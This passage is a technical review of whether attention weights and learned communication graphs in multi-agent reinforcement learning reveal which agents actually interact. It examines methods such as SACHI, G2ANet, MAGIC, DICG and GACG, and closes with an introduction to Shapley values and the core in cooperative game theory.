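SACHI also has no single weight from A to B to interpret, because it computes one set of weights for the whole graph before message passing begins and another in each layer. In the published equations, the first set only determines which agents count as neighbours. Softmax weights are never zero, so every agent counts as a neighbour and the first set has no other effect. The software may use this set differently, so an analyst would need to check the code.

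The experiments compare SACHI with twelve other methods on five tasks. The table gives final rewards averaged over five training runs (higher is better) and lists one competitor, DGN, separately.

| Task | SACHI | DGN | Best of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −25.39 | −41.95 | −27.34 |
| Crypto | 48.00 | 48.00 | 50.00 |
| Speaker-Listener | −17.22 | −17.82 | −18.45 |
| Adversary | 85.04 | 83.54 | 81.55 |
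| Disperse | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.36 |

SACHI was consistently at or near the top, but DGN was close on every task except Reference. Gupta and colleagues describe DGN as treating all neighbours equally. If so, learned weights added little on the other four tasks. But Shaik and colleagues describe DGN as using graph attention, and until that is settled, the comparison is weak evidence about whether learned weights were necessary.

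The ablations test this more directly. In Reference, two agents must each reach a landmark, but only an agent's partner can see which one. The researchers replaced SACHI's query-key layers with alternatives that had the same number of parameters, so that a larger network could not explain the differences:

| How agents combine information | Approximate reward |
|---|---|
| Query-key attention | −26 |
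| Graph attention | −30 |
| Graph convolution, with no learned weights | −35 |
| Ordinary network that ignores the graph | −40 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that SACHI's advantage comes from messages that depend on the content of both the sender and the receiver, and the order of the results supports this. The original graph attention formula ranks neighbours in the same order for every agent, which may also help explain its lower score. In SACHI's graph, each agent is a neighbour of both itself and its partner. Each agent should give its partner more weight than itself here, but a single attention head using the original formula cannot make both agents do so.

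The ablation is limited evidence about influence, though, because an agent with one partner never has to choose between teammates. The result also varied a lot between training runs. In a separate ablation, the standard-error bands for a single head, the setting used in the main experiments, were about 20 points wide, five times the gap between query-key and graph attention.

Longer training narrowed the differences between the complete methods. After two million steps on Reference, SACHI scored −25.39 and QMIX, which has no attention layer between its agents, scored −28.81. After ten million, they scored −22.17 and −23.84. DICG, another competitor, improved from −34.97 to −22.92 over the same period. The researchers emphasise how much faster SACHI learns. Attention between agents seems to have done more to speed up learning than to make a good policy possible.

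The SACHI paper says the model learns which interactions matter. The ablation supports the weaker claim that how agents combine information affects their reward. It does not compare the attention weight on any particular agent with that agent's effect.

### Actions as nodes

In most of these systems, each node is an agent. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) made each node a pair of an agent and one of its available actions, so six agents with two actions each give twelve nodes.

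Each node's features encode the agent's observation and the candidate action. Attention layers pass information among all twelve nodes. The method then averages the results over each agent's nodes to produce a "coordination context", which the agent uses with its observation to choose an action. This happens before any agent has acted, so a weight from A's "act" node to B's "act" node concerns an action B could take, whether or not B takes it.

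The main test is a one-step game called Top-K Selection. Each of six agents receives a private random number between 0 and 1. The team's reward is +1 if only the two agents with the highest numbers act, and −1 otherwise. If each agent acts only when its number is above 2/3, exactly two agents act in 32.9% of games, and those two always have the highest numbers. The researchers give this figure as the limit for agents that decide independently.

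Action-Graph Policies succeeded in 95.7% of games, while the other methods ranged from 23.2% to 45.0%. DCG's 45.0% exceeds the supposed limit for independent agents. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to random variation and training effects, but they also note that methods like DCG allow messages when agents act, so the limit need not apply to them.

Every node contains its agent's private number, so the attention layers can give each agent information about all six numbers. An agent that knows them can work out whether it is in the top two without modelling how actions depend on one another. Much of the main result, the improvement over independent agents, may therefore come from this shared information.

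One ablation removed all links between different agents' nodes, and another removed the graph completely. In both, performance fell to roughly the level of the independent methods, which is good evidence that the policy uses information from other agents. But both ablations also cut off the other agents' private numbers, so they don't separate the effect of sharing observations from the effect of modelling actions. They also don't test whether the learned weights do better than equal ones.

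The heat maps show the weights between all twelve nodes at the end of training, for each head and for their average. Some heads mostly compare an agent's own two actions. Others link the "act" nodes of different agents, and this pattern dominates the average. In a second version of the game, where the team receives a penalty if two agents with similar numbers both act, several heads put large weights from "act" nodes to other agents' "do not act" nodes. Gupta and colleagues interpret the links between "act" nodes as an implicit count of how many agents will act, and the links from "act" to "do not act" nodes as a sign that the network has learned which actions conflict.

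The difference between the two games is suggestive, because the attention pattern changed when the rules did. The researchers also argue that the large weights between different agents rule out an essentially independent policy. But ten of the twelve nodes belong to other agents, so even equal attention would put 83% of the weight on them. The ablations are much better evidence against an independent policy than the heat maps are.

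Pictures of communication graphs need similar caution. Captions on the project page for *Understanding Graph Attention for Learning Multi-Agent Coordination* (Tu, Chang and Gao, 2026) describe "focused corridors" of communication, and hubs that stabilise the team's overall intent as the team grows from 5 to 50 agents. The page illustrates these claims with diagrams and recorded episodes. A hub in a diagram could be a real coordinator or only a product of the original formula's fixed ranking. Removing the hub's messages and measuring the team's performance would help distinguish the two.

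### Reading competition from one agent's view

In *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Motokawa and Sugawara (2023) drew conclusions about rivalry from individual attention weights. Their architecture, DA6, has no graph between agents. Each agent applies attention to patches of its own 7-by-7 view of a grid, and a patch may contain another agent. A separate module supplies wider information, such as the agent's position on the whole grid.

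Eight agents collect two kinds of object, and each type of agent earns reward only for certain objects in certain regions. Types B and C compete for the same objects in the upper-right region, but of the two, only B can collect them in the lower-left. With global position, DA6 agents earned an average of 450 per episode, while an earlier version that used the position but didn't let it affect attention earned 398. This comparison shows that the design improved performance, but the claims about competition are based on a few scenes that the researchers arranged.

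In two scenes, B sees a near object and a far one, with C close to the near object. In two others, the objects are equally far away, and the researchers vary whether there are seven more objects to the right, outside B's view. They also ran each scene without C:

| Scene | B's weight on C | B's move without C | B's move with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right, near and far objects | 0.128 | To the near object | To the far object |
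| Lower left, near and far objects | 0.106 | To the near object | To the near object |
| Equal distances, no extra objects | 0.062 | Left | Left |
| Equal distances, seven extra objects to the right | 0.124 | Right | Right |

In the last scene, B gives the object on the right a weight of 0.178 and C a weight of 0.124, which is twice the weight C had without the extra objects. Motokawa and Sugawara say the weight on C increased because C could now compete for the same objects. But B also goes right when C is absent, and its chosen direction did not change when the weight on C doubled.

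In the upper-right scene, C's presence does change B's move. B gives way and heads for the far object, which is what we would expect if it had learned to avoid a rival. The evidence for this is the comparison of B's moves with and without C, and it would be just as strong if nobody had looked at the weights. The weights themselves separate the cases poorly, since 0.128 goes with a changed move and 0.124 with an unchanged one. (The first two scenes also use a differently trained model from the last two, so small differences between them may mean nothing.)

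The researchers interpret the 0.128 as a sign that C is worth coordinating with to avoid competition, and the 0.124 as a sign that C is a competitor. Both interpretations depend on what they already knew about the scene. They acknowledge that they have shown explainability only qualitatively, and warn that the lack of a quantitative test could be fatal in critical applications such as self-driving systems.

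## Learning which agents are connected

Softmax gives every neighbour a positive weight, so it can't remove a link. If twenty cars can all receive messages from one another, the graph has 380 one-way links both before and after training. To get a sparser graph from the weights, an analyst has to choose a cut-off and drop the links whose weights fall below it.

Any cut-off is hard to justify, because an agent's attention weights are shares of a fixed total. With a cut-off of 0.1, an agent that divides its attention equally among four neighbours keeps all four links, while one with nineteen neighbours loses them all. With hard attention, the network instead learns whether each link exists.

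### G2ANet's two stages

In *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced G2ANet, which first cuts some links between agents and then weights the rest. They argued that softmax weights are only relative, and that the small weights on unimportant agents reduce the attention left for important ones.

G2ANet starts from a complete graph, with a link between every pair of agents. At each time step, it does the following for each receiving agent i:

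1. It encodes every agent's observation as a feature vector h.
2. It pairs hᵢ with each other agent's vector hⱼ and feeds the pairs, one after another, into a bidirectional LSTM.
3. From the LSTM's output for each pair, it chooses a value Hᵢⱼ of 1 (keep the link) or 0 (cut it).
4. It computes soft weights Sᵢⱼ with query-key attention.
5. It adds up the other agents' features, xᵢ = Σⱼ HᵢⱼSᵢⱼhⱼ, and the policy uses hᵢ and xᵢ to choose an action.

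An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence and carries a memory from one item to the next. If it read the list of agents in one direction only, its decision about A's link to B could not use information about C and D, which come later in the list. The bidirectional version reads the list both ways, so the decision can depend on them too. But agents have no natural order, and an LSTM's output depends on the order of its input, so renumbering the agents could change which links are kept.

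The yes-or-no choice is difficult to train because training makes small changes to a network's parameters, and a small change to a score usually doesn't change the choice. To get around this, G2ANet uses the Gumbel-softmax function, which adds random noise to the scores for "keep" and "cut" and then applies a sharpened softmax. The result is close to 0 or 1 but still varies smoothly with the scores, so training can adjust them.

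### A cut agent still takes a share

The printed formula for the soft weights has an odd consequence. If sᵢⱼ is the query-key score, then

Sᵢⱼ = exp(Hᵢⱼsᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Hᵢₖsᵢₖ)

When G2ANet cuts a link, H is 0, so the exponential is exp(0) = 1. The cut agent adds nothing to xᵢ, because step 5 multiplies by H again, but it still adds 1 to the denominator of every agent's weight.

Suppose A's scores are 1 for B, −1 for C and 0.5 for D, and the network cuts the link to D:

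| Rule | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with no cutting | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1 |
| G2ANet's soft weights S | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1 |
| G2ANet's weights in the sum, H × S | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.76 |
| H moved outside the exponential | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |

An analyst who plotted only S would rank D, which A ignores, above C, which A listens to. This is an easy mistake because Liu and colleagues call S the final weight of the link.

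The dilution they objected to also remains. If A keeps only B, with a score of 1, B's weight is 0.58 when A cuts two other agents and 0.13 when it cuts eighteen. As a useful side effect, the formula lets A take in less than a full share of information, or none if it cuts every link. For the critic version, the paper sets the product H × S proportional to the same exponential, which cannot be right for a cut agent because the product is 0 and the exponential is 1. The software may differ from the printed formulas.

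### Cars and predators

The main test was Traffic Junction, where cars follow fixed routes through crossings and choose at each step whether to accelerate or brake. A collision costs 10 points, and there is a small penalty for time on the road. Liu and colleagues set the cars' vision to zero, so each car knew only its own position and had to learn about the others from messages. They compared the policy version of G2ANet, called GA-Comm, with CommNet, which averages all the other agents' messages, and IC3Net, which lets each agent choose whether to send. The success rates are averages over ten runs:

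| Number of cars | GA-Comm | IC3Net | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.7% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 97.6% | 90.8% | 78.8% |
| 20 | 82.3% | 70.9% | 6.5% |

GA-Comm's lead grew with the number of cars, as expected if ignoring irrelevant cars helps. But the three methods differ in more than link cutting, and the comparison does not include a version of G2ANet without its first stage.

In Predator-Prey, five slow predators chased two faster prey and earned 10 points for a capture. Here G2ANet was part of the critic. After 1,500 training episodes, it had a higher average reward than Actor-Attention-Critic, which uses soft attention alone, though it learned more slowly at first. The paper shows these results as learning curves, without final scores.

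Liu and colleagues interpret the learned graphs as groups of partners. At one moment in Traffic Junction, the cars formed four main groups, each near a crossing, and one car gave more weight to two of its partners than to a third. In Predator-Prey, agents 1, 2 and 3 attended mostly to one another while chasing one prey, and agent 4 attended most to agent 5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method models the relationships in the game well.

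These are single moments chosen for illustration. Cars near the same crossing are also near one another, so a rule that linked each car to its closest neighbours might have drawn much the same groups. Neither example tests whether the cars would have crashed without the links. (Some later methods, such as Group-Aware Coordination Graph, model groups explicitly.)

### MAGIC's scheduler

*Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming* (Niu, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) presents MAGIC, a method with two modules. The Scheduler decides which agents send messages to which others at each time step, and the Message Processor weights and combines the messages that arrive.

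The Scheduler passes the agents' messages through a graph attention layer, joins the results in pairs and uses Gumbel-softmax to choose a 0 or 1 for each direction of each pair, so one agent may send to another without receiving from it. When agents exchange several rounds of messages, each round can have its own graph. The Scheduler does not run an LSTM over the agents, and with ten agents GA-Comm took four times as long to train.

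The Message Processor places the 0-or-1 value g outside the exponential:

αᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ gᵢₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

A cut agent now gets no share of the attention, as in the last row of the table above. The score e is the original graph attention score, so each head still ranks senders in the same order for every receiver, but the Scheduler can compensate by giving receivers different senders.

The clearest test of link cutting was a simulated football attack by three learning players against a defender and a goalkeeper. Cutting links helped in the 2021 results, where MAGIC scored in 98.2% of episodes, compared with 91.0% without the Scheduler and 88.8% for GA-Comm. But Niu and colleagues note that each player could already observe the complete state of the game. The deleted links therefore cannot be explained simply as carrying useless information, and fewer messages may just have made learning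 easier.

Niu and colleagues switched off MAGIC's Scheduler for the 20-car Traffic Junction and let every car send messages to every other, so its 98.0% on that task is not a success for learned graphs. In the same experiments, GA-Comm reached 95.8% and CommNet 66.7%, far above the 82.3% and 6.5% reported for them in 2019, so the results also depend heavily on the set-up.

They also mapped who communicated with whom in one Predator-Prey episode with ten predators. Links were dense until the first predator found the prey at step 23, and sparse afterwards. This fits the task, since a predator has little reason to communicate once the search is over. The maps are better evidence of when agents communicate than of which partners matter.

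The graphs learned by MAGIC and GA-Comm can be roughly compared in a smaller version with three predators, where neither was very sparse. MAGIC's graph had a density of 0.644 and GA-Comm's 0.514, where 1 means that every possible link is present. The measure evidently counts each agent's possible link to itself, because CommNet, which always uses all six links between different agents, had a density of 0.667, or six out of nine. If so, GA-Comm kept about 77% of the links it could have used.

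### Attention as a soft graph

The Deep Implicit Coordination Graph removes no links at all. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the softmax weights into a matrix M, with a row for each receiver and a column for each sender. An ordinary adjacency matrix contains a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere, while M contains fractions. Each layer then computes

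H′ = σ(MHW)

where H holds all the agents' features, W is a learned matrix and σ is a nonlinear function. The network adds the agents' original features back at the end. Because nothing in this calculation is a yes-or-no choice, ordinary training works without Gumbel-softmax.

The matrix M can still mislead someone who reads it as a graph. An earlier version of the paper, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2020), specifies two layers for the predator and StarCraft tasks, and both use the same M. Suppose A gives 0.2 to itself, 0.7 to B and 0.1 to C, while B gives C 0.8 and C gives itself 0.5. If we leave out W and σ, A's total weight on C's original features after two layers is

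0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.63

A's direct weight on C is only 0.1, but most of what A receives comes from C by way of B.

The method can be used in a policy or a critic. In the 2021 results, the critic version won 87% of games in a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, compared with 60% for QMIX and 55% for DCG, which learns a payoff for each linked pair of agents on a fixed graph. The critic version won no games in a harder battle. On the 20-car Traffic Junction, it succeeded 82.2% of the time with learned weights and 72.0% when Li and colleagues replaced them with equal ones. The learned weights therefore helped on that task, although they affected only the critic and the cars acted without messages.

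Li and colleagues also varied the rules of their predator task, in which two predators had to be next to a prey to catch it and a predator that tried alone incurred a penalty. As the penalty rose, predators gave more weight to distant teammates. This is stronger evidence than a picture of a single moment, because the change matches a greater need to find partners. However, the result is an average over five runs, so it does not show whether any particular pair of agents had a similar link in each run.

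### Attention against random links

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, compared several ways of choosing links within the same kind of system. Their network estimates a payoff qᵢⱼ for every pair of agents and every pair of actions. Their preferred measure of a link's importance is

ζᵢⱼ = maxₐᵢ Varₐⱼ[qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)]

To score the link between agents i and j, the system calculates the variance of the estimated payoff over j's possible actions for each action of i, and uses the largest value. A link is important if j's action greatly affects the payoff, which is close to the idea of strategic dependence. The system keeps a fixed fraction of the links, starting with the most important.

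In another version, the researchers ranked links by query-key attention weights. They also tested random links and the complete graph. The table gives final scores averaged over eight runs (higher is better), with ranges where they tried three variants of the training objective:

| Task | Complete graph | Random links | Payoff variance | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 35.7–50.0 | 37.1–45.8 | 49.4–52.5 | 25.3 |
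| Pursuit | 4.74–4.80 | 4.71–4.74 | 4.74–4.83 | 4.75 |
| Hallway | 1.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sensor | 0–7.38 | 7.39–15.0 | 25.8–26.5 | 7.42 |
| Gather | 0.80–0.99 | 0.81–0.99 | 0.83–0.99 | 0.52 |
| Disperse | 8.02–8.14 | 7.71–8.29 | 8.50–8.58 | 9.45 |

Attention did worse than random links in Aloha, Hallway and Gather. It failed almost completely in Hallway, where members of a group must reach a goal at the same time. Attention was the best method in Disperse, where agents must staff whichever hospital needs them but each sees only its local hospital's needs.

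A likely reason is that attention selects agents whose observations are useful, which suits Disperse, while the other tasks depend more on matching actions. The attention version also used its weights to scale the payoffs during training, so some of its failures may come from poor learning as well as poor links. Even so, training attention to increase reward does not guarantee that its largest weights mark the links a team needs.

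### Graphs proposed by language models

In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (April 2026) use a small language model instead of reward training to choose the links between agents. At the start of each episode, a hand-written program describes each agent's observation in a sentence. The language model reads these descriptions and returns a table of numbers between 0 and 1 for how much each pair should coordinate. The system makes the table symmetric, scales each row to sum to 1 and adds a link from each agent to itself. Two graph layers use the table to combine the agents' features, and QMIX learns the policies. The graph stays fixed throughout the episode.

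The table shows final returns after two million steps, averaged over five runs. Independent learners and VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, never came first.

| Task | Language-model graph | DCG | Deep Implicit Coordination Graph | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −8.3 | −8.6 | −10.2 | −12.8 |
| Speaker-Listener | −16.9 | −21.2 | −23.2 | −18.6 |
| Reference | −34.4 | −28.2 | −35.1 | −29.9 |
| Adversary | 62.9 | 38.8 | 34.3 | 6.4 |

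The language-model graph ranked first on three tasks and third on Reference, though the paper describes it as second there. It outperformed the attention graph on all four tasks, even though the language model was given no rewards. DCG, which used a fixed graph, also outperformed the attention graph on all four. These results suggest that reward training does not reliably find the most useful links.

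However, the result is weaker evidence about links than it looks. Speaker-Listener and Reference have only two agents each, so there is no choice of partner. The researchers say the graph correctly shows that the listener needs the speaker's information, but the language model must give both directions the same score. Scaling the rows can make the two directions differ only if the model gives the agents different scores for themselves.

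The largest gain was on Adversary, where all five language models tested scored between 59.6 and 62.9. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 60.8 on Adversary but −19.0 on Push, worse than every competing method. This suggests that much of the gain on Adversary came from combining the agents' observations, regardless of the exact weights. Running the same network with a complete or random graph would have tested this, but the study includes neither comparison.

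The training budget also matters. On Reference, the Deep Implicit Coordination Graph (DICG in the SACHI experiments) improved greatly with longer training, so Gupta and colleagues may have measured how quickly training finds a useful graph more than how good the graph eventually becomes.

### Whether different runs find the same graph

A network's weights usually start at random values, so researchers repeat the training with several random seeds. Two runs can reach the same reward with different graphs, but the papers on G2ANet, MAGIC and the Deep Implicit Coordination Graph average rewards over five or ten runs without comparing the links learned in each run.

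Studies of other networks give reason to expect this. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that attention in text classifiers could vary greatly between seeds, depending on the dataset, and *SEAT* (2022) also found ordinary attention unstable. *Learning Mechanically Driven Emergent Behavior with Message Passing Neural Networks* (2022) trained one graph network from ten starting points and found that an explanation tool identified different links as important in the same mechanical structure, depending on the starting point.

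*GRAFT* (2026) measured how well selections of input features, rather than links, agreed between seeds. It used the Jaccard index, the number of features two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. The index ranged from 0.11 for a graph attention network on one dataset to 1.00 for a different kind of network on another.

Better starting values for attention sometimes lead to a more accurate result. *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2019) reports 100 runs on a task where the correct attention was known. The quality of the learned attention depended on how close its starting values were to the best ones, and accuracy approached 100% only when attention was nearly perfect.

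Learning agents add a further source of variation, because their behaviour determines the data they learn from. Wang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which errors in the estimated payoffs lead to a poor graph, which then affects what the network learns about payoffs. In one StarCraft battle, learning diverged until they changed how the network represented actions.

To compare runs fairly, researchers would need to give every trained network the same recorded situations, measure how much the networks' links overlap, and allow for chance. If two graphs each keep a random fraction p of the links, their expected Jaccard index is roughly p/(2 − p), which is 0.18 when p is 0.3 but 0.67 when p is 0.8. Dense graphs therefore overlap substantially even if the networks have learned no real structure.

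The two graphs could differ because one team learned to follow agent A and the other learned to follow agent B, in which case each graph could correctly describe its own team. Networks with the same design may also share a bias, such as favouring nearby agents, so matching graphs could both be wrong.

### Sparse graphs that keep the reward

When a team performs as well after losing half its links, the remaining links are not necessarily the true ones, because several sparse graphs may work equally well. In Gather, five agents must all reach the same goal, and only those that start near the best goal know which one it is. Wang and colleagues point out that the others could coordinate with an agent that knows. If two agents know, a graph centred on either would work, and removing every link to the other would not reduce performance, even though its information was just as relevant.

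*GCS* (2022) reports that when links were deleted from a learned coordination graph, reward held up better than with a fixed graph, and presents this as stability. The same test can also count against the links, because if deleting one leaves the reward almost unchanged, the team did not need it, at least while the others remained.

Sparse graphs can also help for reasons unrelated to relevance. In teams of language-model agents, *Graph-GRPO* (2026) reports an average accuracy over six benchmarks of 82.2% with the complete graph, 85.3% with random links and 92.5% with learned links. It attributes the complete graph's lower accuracy to information overload. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) attributes part of the success of irregular sparse graphs to random shortcuts, which shorten the average path between agents. The choice of links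 matters, since learned links outperform random ones, but sparsity alone accounts for some of the improvement over the complete graph.

The designer also often decides what fraction of the links to cut. Wang and colleagues tuned this fraction for each task, removing 90% of the links in Sensor but only 30% in Gather. G2ANet and MAGIC learn how many links to keep, but their published training objectives contain no penalty for keeping a link, so an irrelevant one can remain if it does no harm.

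When researchers know the real links, they can check a learned graph against them. This was possible with the simulated particles used to test Neural Relational Inference, which infers links from recorded motion. Otherwise, researchers can cut links one at a time and see what changes. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses such cuts in teams of language models to train a network that predicts which links to keep. Cutting links one at a time would still miss the pair of informed agents in Gather, because when one agent's link is cut, the other still supplies the information.

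## From pairwise weights to groups and coalitions

A learned graph has a weight or a yes-or-no choice for each pair of agents, but a coalition can have more than two members. Some researchers add groups to the attention network, so that an agent attends to groups as well as individuals. Others estimate what a set of agents achieves together, which is closer to how game theory defines a coalition's worth. In either case, the source of the groups matters, because a network that receives them as input has not discovered them.

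### Attention between agents, then between groups

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network* (Ryu, Shin and Park, 2020) introduces HAMA, a method for games with both allies and opponents. The designers assign every agent to a group before training, using what they know about the game. In a predator-prey game, for example, the predators are one group, the prey another and the obstacles a third.

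Agent i then combines what it observes in two stages:

1. For each group k, it encodes every visible member j together with itself as a vector hᵢⱼᵏ. Softmax weights αᵢⱼᵏ combine these vectors into a summary of the group, gᵢᵏ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼᵏhᵢⱼᵏ.
2. A second softmax gives each group a weight βᵢᵏ, and the agent's final features are hᵢ = Σₖ βᵢᵏgᵢᵏ.

The policy and the critic each have their own copy of this network. The policy's copy uses only the agent's own observation, so the agents do not exchange messages.

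An agent's overall weight on another agent is its weight on that agent's group multiplied by its weight on that agent within the group. Suppose A and B are one group, C and D are the other, and A does not attend to itself. B then has a within-group weight of 1, because A has no other partner. If A gives its own group 0.4 and the rival group 0.6, and divides its attention to the rivals 0.7 to C and 0.3 to D, the overall weights are 0.4 for B, 0.42 for C and 0.18 for D. Each group also has its own encoder, so vectors from different groups can differ in magnitude, and a large group weight need not mean a large contribution.

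The most demanding comparison was a game with three predators and three prey, in which predators could hunt together or separately. HAMA's predators scored 3.36 against prey trained with Actor-Attention-Critic, whose own predators scored 0.33. With a single prey to catch, both methods' predators scored 0.39 against that kind of prey. Ryu and colleagues also removed parts of the predators' network and tested each version against HAMA's prey:

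| Predators' network | Score |
|---|---|
| Single graph, attention between agents (similar to Actor-Attention-Critic) | 0.07 |
| Groups, no attention | 0.57 |
| Groups, attention between groups only | 0.37 |
| Groups, attention between agents only | 1.03 |
| Groups, attention at both levels | 1.19 |

Supplying the groups raised the score even without attention, although the first two versions may differ in other ways. Attention between agents then nearly doubled the score. Attention between groups lowered the score when used alone but added 0.16 when combined with attention between agents. That gain is small given standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.09 and only three training runs.

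Yet the group weights are the ones Ryu and colleagues interpret strategically. They take a large weight on an agent's own group as a sign of cooperation, and a large weight on another group as a sign of competition. Their evidence is a plot of one situation, in which predators 1 and 3 gave more and more weight to their fellow predators as they drove a prey into a corner, while predator 2 attended to the prey and tried to catch one itself.

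The plot fits the interpretation, but a predator that watched its teammates in order to hunt elsewhere could show the same weights. The labels "cooperation" and "competition" also come from the groups the designers supplied. If they had put predator 3 in the prey's group by mistake, predator 1's attention to it would have counted as competition.

### Groups from positions and observations

*BGC* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) groups agents by position. During training, each agent is linked to its two nearest neighbours, and the original graph attention formula weights these links. A penalty pushes the group features of unlinked agents apart until they differ by a set amount. The method improved on QMIX in StarCraft battles, especially those with more agents. Plots of the group features showed nearby agents forming clusters, but this largely reflects the design, which links nearby agents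 and separates the features of the others.

To let BGC's agents act without messages once trained, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce each agent's group features from that agent's own observations. The win rate stayed within 1% of the original. This version doesn't use the attention weights to make decisions, though they may have shaped what the agents learned.

*Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2024) presents GACG, a method that groups agents by their recent observations. GACG draws information about links from both pairs and groups of agents. An attention network uses current observations to give each pair a score μᵢⱼ, while a separate module uses the last ten steps of observations to divide the agents into a number of groups that the designers choose. The method then samples all the link strengths from a joint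 normal distribution with means μᵢⱼ, and the agents exchange information over the resulting graph.

Group membership enters through the covariances, which determine which links vary together. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if agents i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The covariance of link i–j with link l–k is

Mᵢⱼ × Mₗₖ

Duan and colleagues intend two links to vary together only if all four agents are in one group, but the printed formula does something else. With the groups {A,B} and {C,D}, the links A–B and C–D have a covariance of 1 × 1 = 1, although they belong to different groups. The formula amounts to drawing a single random number z at each step, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and adding it to every link inside any group:

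- Links within a group have strength μᵢⱼ + z.
- Links between groups have strength μᵢⱼ.

Suppose A's score is 0.6 for its group-mate B and 0.3 for C. If z is 0.5, A's links to B and C have strengths of 1.1 and 0.3. If z is −0.5, the strengths are 0.1 and 0.3, so A's link to its group-mate is the weaker one. Grouping two agents makes their link more variable but no stronger on average, so an analyst could not recover the groups by looking for strong links.

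The method also uses a group distance loss, which is the average difference in behaviour between groups divided by the average difference within them. The stated aim is to make members of a group behave alike and different groups behave differently. But training minimises the loss, and minimising this ratio would do the opposite unless its weight in the total loss is negative. The software may differ from the paper on both points.

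In learning curves from six StarCraft maps, GACG and the competing methods reached similar win rates on two maps, and GACG generally did better on the other four. Using group information worked better than giving each link its own independent noise. With eight agents, two groups gave the best results, both on a map with two types of unit and on a map where all eight were identical. This shows that using two groups helped training, but because all the agents shared one reward, it doesn't show that there were two factions.

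Similar observations are also a doubtful sign of partnership. In Rover-Tower, only the towers can see their surroundings, so clustering by observation would probably put the rovers in one group and the towers in another, separating each rover from its paired tower. But two rivals fighting over the same spot see much the same things.

The successor, *Group Attention Aware Coordination Graph* (2025), keeps this way of forming groups and adds a second set of link weights, which it computes with GATv2, the repaired attention layer, after drawing the graph. The paper criticises GACG for lacking attention, although GACG's pair scores already come from an attention network.

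In the printed equations, the drawn graph affects these new weights only by determining which agents count as neighbours. The equations include no rule for deciding whether a drawn strength such as 0.1 counts as a link. If every nonzero strength counts, all the agents are neighbours and the groups have no effect on the final weights.

On four StarCraft maps, *Group Attention Aware Coordination Graph* reports higher final win rates than QMIX, GACG and the Deep Implicit Coordination Graph, again plotted as curves. Eight attention heads did better than one on a map with two types of unit and about the same on a map with one type. Two graph layers worked better than one, three or four. The ablations do not include a version with the same attention but no groups, so they cannot show whether the groups helped beyond the attention itself.

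### What a coalition is worth

Cooperative game theory starts from what a group could achieve by itself, which none of these methods estimates. The value function v assigns every set of agents S a value v(S), the total reward its members can obtain together. With three agents, v has seven values to specify, one for each agent, each pair and the whole group.

The Shapley value divides the reward of the full group according to what each agent adds. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, and record how much the total rises when agent i joins. Agent i's Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

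φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of agents that does not include i, n is the number of agents, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The formula in *QGNN* (Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2022) omits the sum.

The core is used for a different question, whether the full group can stay together. It contains every division of v(N), the full group's reward, that gives each smaller group of agents at least as much as it could earn on its own. If the core is empty, then however the agents divide the reward, some of them could do better by leaving together.

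Consider two games with three identical agents, in which an agent earns nothing alone:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of any pair | 1 | 1/3 |
| Reward of all three | 1 | 1 |
| Attention weight on each of the other two | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of each agent | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Core | Empty | Contains the equal split |

If the agents' features are identical, softmax gives each agent's two neighbours equal attention weights, whatever the rewards are.

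In game 1, the second agent to join adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each agent joins second in a third of the orders, so each Shapley value is 1/3. In game 2, the first agent to join adds 0, the second adds 1/3 and the third adds 2/3. These average 1/3, so each Shapley value is again 1/3.

For a division (x_A, x_B, x_C) to be in the core of game 1, every pair must receive at least 1:

x_A + x_B ≥ 1, x_A + x_C ≥ 1, x_B + x_C ≥ 1

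Adding these gives 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 3, so the three agents would need at least 1.5 between them. They have only 1, so the core is empty. In game 2, the equal split gives every pair 2/3, twice what it could earn on its own, and nobody has a reason to leave.

Two games can therefore have identical attention weights, and even identical Shapley values, though the full coalition is stable in one and unstable in the other. Three-player Gifting has the same values as game 1, because two players who swap chips share the whole prize and leave the third with nothing. The rules favour no pair, so symmetric weights could not show which alliance will form.

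A model of v(S) built only from individuals and pairs can represent game 2 exactly but not game 1. In game 2, each of the three pairs is worth 1/3, and together they account for the full reward of 1. In game 1, the three pairs add up to 3, so an exact model also needs a term of −2 for the three agents together.

### Contributions of individuals and pairs

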